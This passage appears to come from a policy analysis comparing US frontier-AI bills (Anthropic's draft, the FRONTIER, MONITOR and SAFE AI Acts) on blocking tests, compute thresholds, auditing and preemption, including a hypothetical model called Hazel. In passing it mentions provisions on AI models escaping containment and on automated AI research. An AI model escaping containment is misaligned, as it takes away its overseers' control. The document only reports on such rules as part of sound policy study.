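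Courts ordinarily accept an agency's technical findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. Under the draft, a judge with no training in biology would decide independently whether a novice could use a model's advice to grow a pathogen. Hashim concludes that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is true compared with June, when the department needed no court. But the draft would also supply a stated test, a reasoned judgment and a precedent for the next company, all of which the June decisions lacked. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce anything. Anthropic's fear of enforcement was reasonable after the events of the summer, but a bill written around that fear protects every developer, including reckless ones.

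### Disputes over the rest of the draft

As described earlier, David Sacks objected to the draft's compute trigger of 10^25 operations, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A broad trigger does little harm when it applies to the power to block, because a harmless model above the threshold would not meet the test for blocking. It matters more for the routine duties, because the draft requires outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and that expense would be a burden for a start-up.

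The burden on a small company depends on how demanding the audits would be, which is also disputed. The draft has no licensing requirement for evaluators, which could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. If he is right, crossing the 10^25 threshold would cost a small company very little, which weakens Sacks's objection, but the public would also learn very little from the audits. Better audits would address Bullock's concern but strengthen Sacks's objection, unless the bill exempted small companies.

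The draft was also rigid, because only Congress could strengthen its requirements. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and it overrode the state frontier laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". The economic theory supports this. Under the earlier assumptions, a detailed rule loses its value within a few years if nobody updates it, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

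The preemption clause covered more than state statutes. It was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, which is why Calvin thought it would leave courts with less power than they have now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that this language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He was less definite about the other problems, suggesting that later policy proposals would deal with some of them. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than its main rival on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

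### The FRONTIER Act

That rival was the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The figures are the same as in Anthropic's draft and leave as much to judgement. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material" and an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk, rather than the harm, to be present or impending. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years already poses that risk, so the risk is arguably "present" and the word "imminent"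 adds nothing. A court would probably resist that conclusion, since Congress would hardly define two terms to mean the same thing. But the Secretary would act first and could rely on the literal wording.

The Act controls this discretion mostly through procedure, and there it becomes much more like a set of rules.

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent for that.
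- It lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
- A final order needs a written finding, with its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
- Every order must describe the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

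The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing, and that the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. These deadlines protect a developer well, because the provisional order lapses if the department has not reached a decision in the hearing by day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order unless a provisional order is in force.

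They still would not have prevented the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days, well within the time a provisional order can last. But Anthropic would have received a document stating the preliminary basis for the order and what it had to do to get Fable 5 back.

The sponsors meant this procedure to be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid the hearing by describing the concern differently, for example as foreign access to sensitive technology. This limit on officials also applies only to *frontier* models, which the July text defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose model fell below that threshold would be exempt from emergency orders but could still face the kind of export control that Anthropic faced in June.

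### Who keeps FRONTIER's standards up to date

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This limit conflicts with the instruction to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Capable models already fall below 10^26 because algorithms have become more efficient, so the Under Secretary would have to study the evidence for a lower threshold without being able to adopt one.

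The size tests are better designed. FRONTIER considers research spending as well as revenue, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer, and counts both over three years. A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to write and follow a safety framework, as under the state laws, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. A very large developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The power to issue emergency orders has no size test, so it would also apply to a laboratory with no sales.

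The verification organisation must judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Act defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is the Hand formula again, applied to a whole model. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $20 billion and a possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected loss is $30 billion. A model with expected benefits of $5 billion fails even at 1%. Experts disagree about such probabilities by far more than a factor of three, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Many people would also be surprised that the test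 accepts a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster if the expected benefits are large enough.

The licensing rules limit this freedom somewhat. An applicant must submit its benchmarks and methods in advance, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. These rules would give the standard some stable content without Congress having to write it. They also address Bullock's worry about a race to the bottom, since a verifier that approved inadequate models could lose its licence.

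The July bill would have displaced state laws on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It preserved laws that apply to everybody, so negligence suits and a public nuisance claim like Bonta's could have continued. Trahan issued a summary of a revised version on 19 November (Targeted News Service). The revision no longer displaces stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by early December.

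### Approval before release

Two proposals published at the start of December go further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require approval before anyone could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect give the Trump administration's current practice a legal basis.

If the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the government loses under Anthropic's draft because it has to persuade a court. Under a licensing law, the developer loses because the model stays off the market until the regulator is satisfied. Neither makes the underlying question more precise. A licensing statute with a vague test for approval would still be better than the system of June 2026 if the agency had to publish its reasons, but developers would need to see several decisions before they could predict the next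 one.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, takes the approach Hart described, in which the law gives an expert agency a vague aim. The government would set safety standards that models must meet. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before internal use or release, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A victim of something like the Hugging Face attack might then have a claim without proving carelessness, which would bring the law closer to Weil's proposal.

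SAFE is the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think the two powers together would let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would need a measure, and the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan over training loss shows how hard it is to find one that developers cannot manipulate. CAISI could at least change the measure without going back to Congress.

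The weakness of this approach is that most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency estimated earlier, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost fifteenfold in that time. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, and so could halt models before the standards to guide that power were finished.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. The duty of care would have revived the most disputed phrase in SB 1047 at the national level.

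The next table compares the four main proposals. The FRONTIER column describes the July text except where it says otherwise.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Test for blocking | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with the same level of harm | No approval from the regulator | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
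| Who decides | A federal court | The Commerce Secretary, then a hearing and the courts | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who gives "safe" its content | Self-certified evaluators | Licensed verifiers, under federal regulations | The regulator, with independent verifiers | The government |
| How it changes | Act of Congress | New regulations, but the compute line can only rise | Decisions of the regulator | New federal standards |
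| State frontier laws | Displaced | Displaced in July; stronger ones survive in the revision | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

### One model under four proposals

Hazel is an imaginary model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Its developer plans to release it in ten days. In tests, 25% of novices with Hazel's help completed a difficult step in producing a dangerous virus, compared with 10% of those working without it. Biologists disagree about whether the novices could manage the remaining steps, and nobody knows of any plot to produce the virus.

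Under Anthropic's draft, Hazel probably goes on sale. The Commerce Department can go to court because Hazel is above the compute line, but the department has good evidence only of a dangerous ability and none of an attack in preparation. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean "about to happen" will refuse the order. A judge who follows the hazardous-waste cases might grant it, but would first have to settle the biologists' disagreement without deferring to anyone, while the developer described how a delay would hurt its customers.

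FRONTIER's July text gives the Secretary no power over Hazel, which took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, unless its developer distilled it from a larger model that was already under an order. Such an order also covers later models trained largely on the larger model's outputs. If Hazel had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the same test results might have supported a provisional order within days, on the argument that the risk was present. The government could then have kept the model off the market for up to 135 days, 45 under the provisional order and 90 under the final one, before it had to justify a renewal.

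If MONITOR's definition of an advanced model covers Hazel, the developer cannot release it in ten days unless the regulator has approved it by then. The disagreement between the biologists now counts against the company. The company might run a longer trial that tests the remaining steps, or add safeguards and apply again. The number of months this takes would depend as much on the regulator's staff as on the evidence.

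SAFE would give the clearest answer, but only once the standards existed. Suppose one standard prohibited any model from raising novices' success at this step by more than ten percentage points, and Hazel raised it by fifteen. The company's internal evaluators would have found this before employees began to use the model, and the developer would have known the limit when it designed the safeguards. The standard would share the faults of any rule, since it would block Hazel even if novices could not complete the remaining steps. During the first 18 months, however, the Secretary would decide by judging whether Hazel was unacceptably dangerous.

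### The White House accord

While Congress considers these bills, the administration is writing its own standards. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

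The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the audit standards are due. The wording of the standards will matter more than the deadline. If they require "adequate controls" over a model's parameters, each auditor will decide what is adequate, and the answer may differ for each of the six companies. If they require two named employees to approve every copy, an auditor can check the logs for those approvals. Either version would be a public statement of what the government expects from developers if the administration publishes it.
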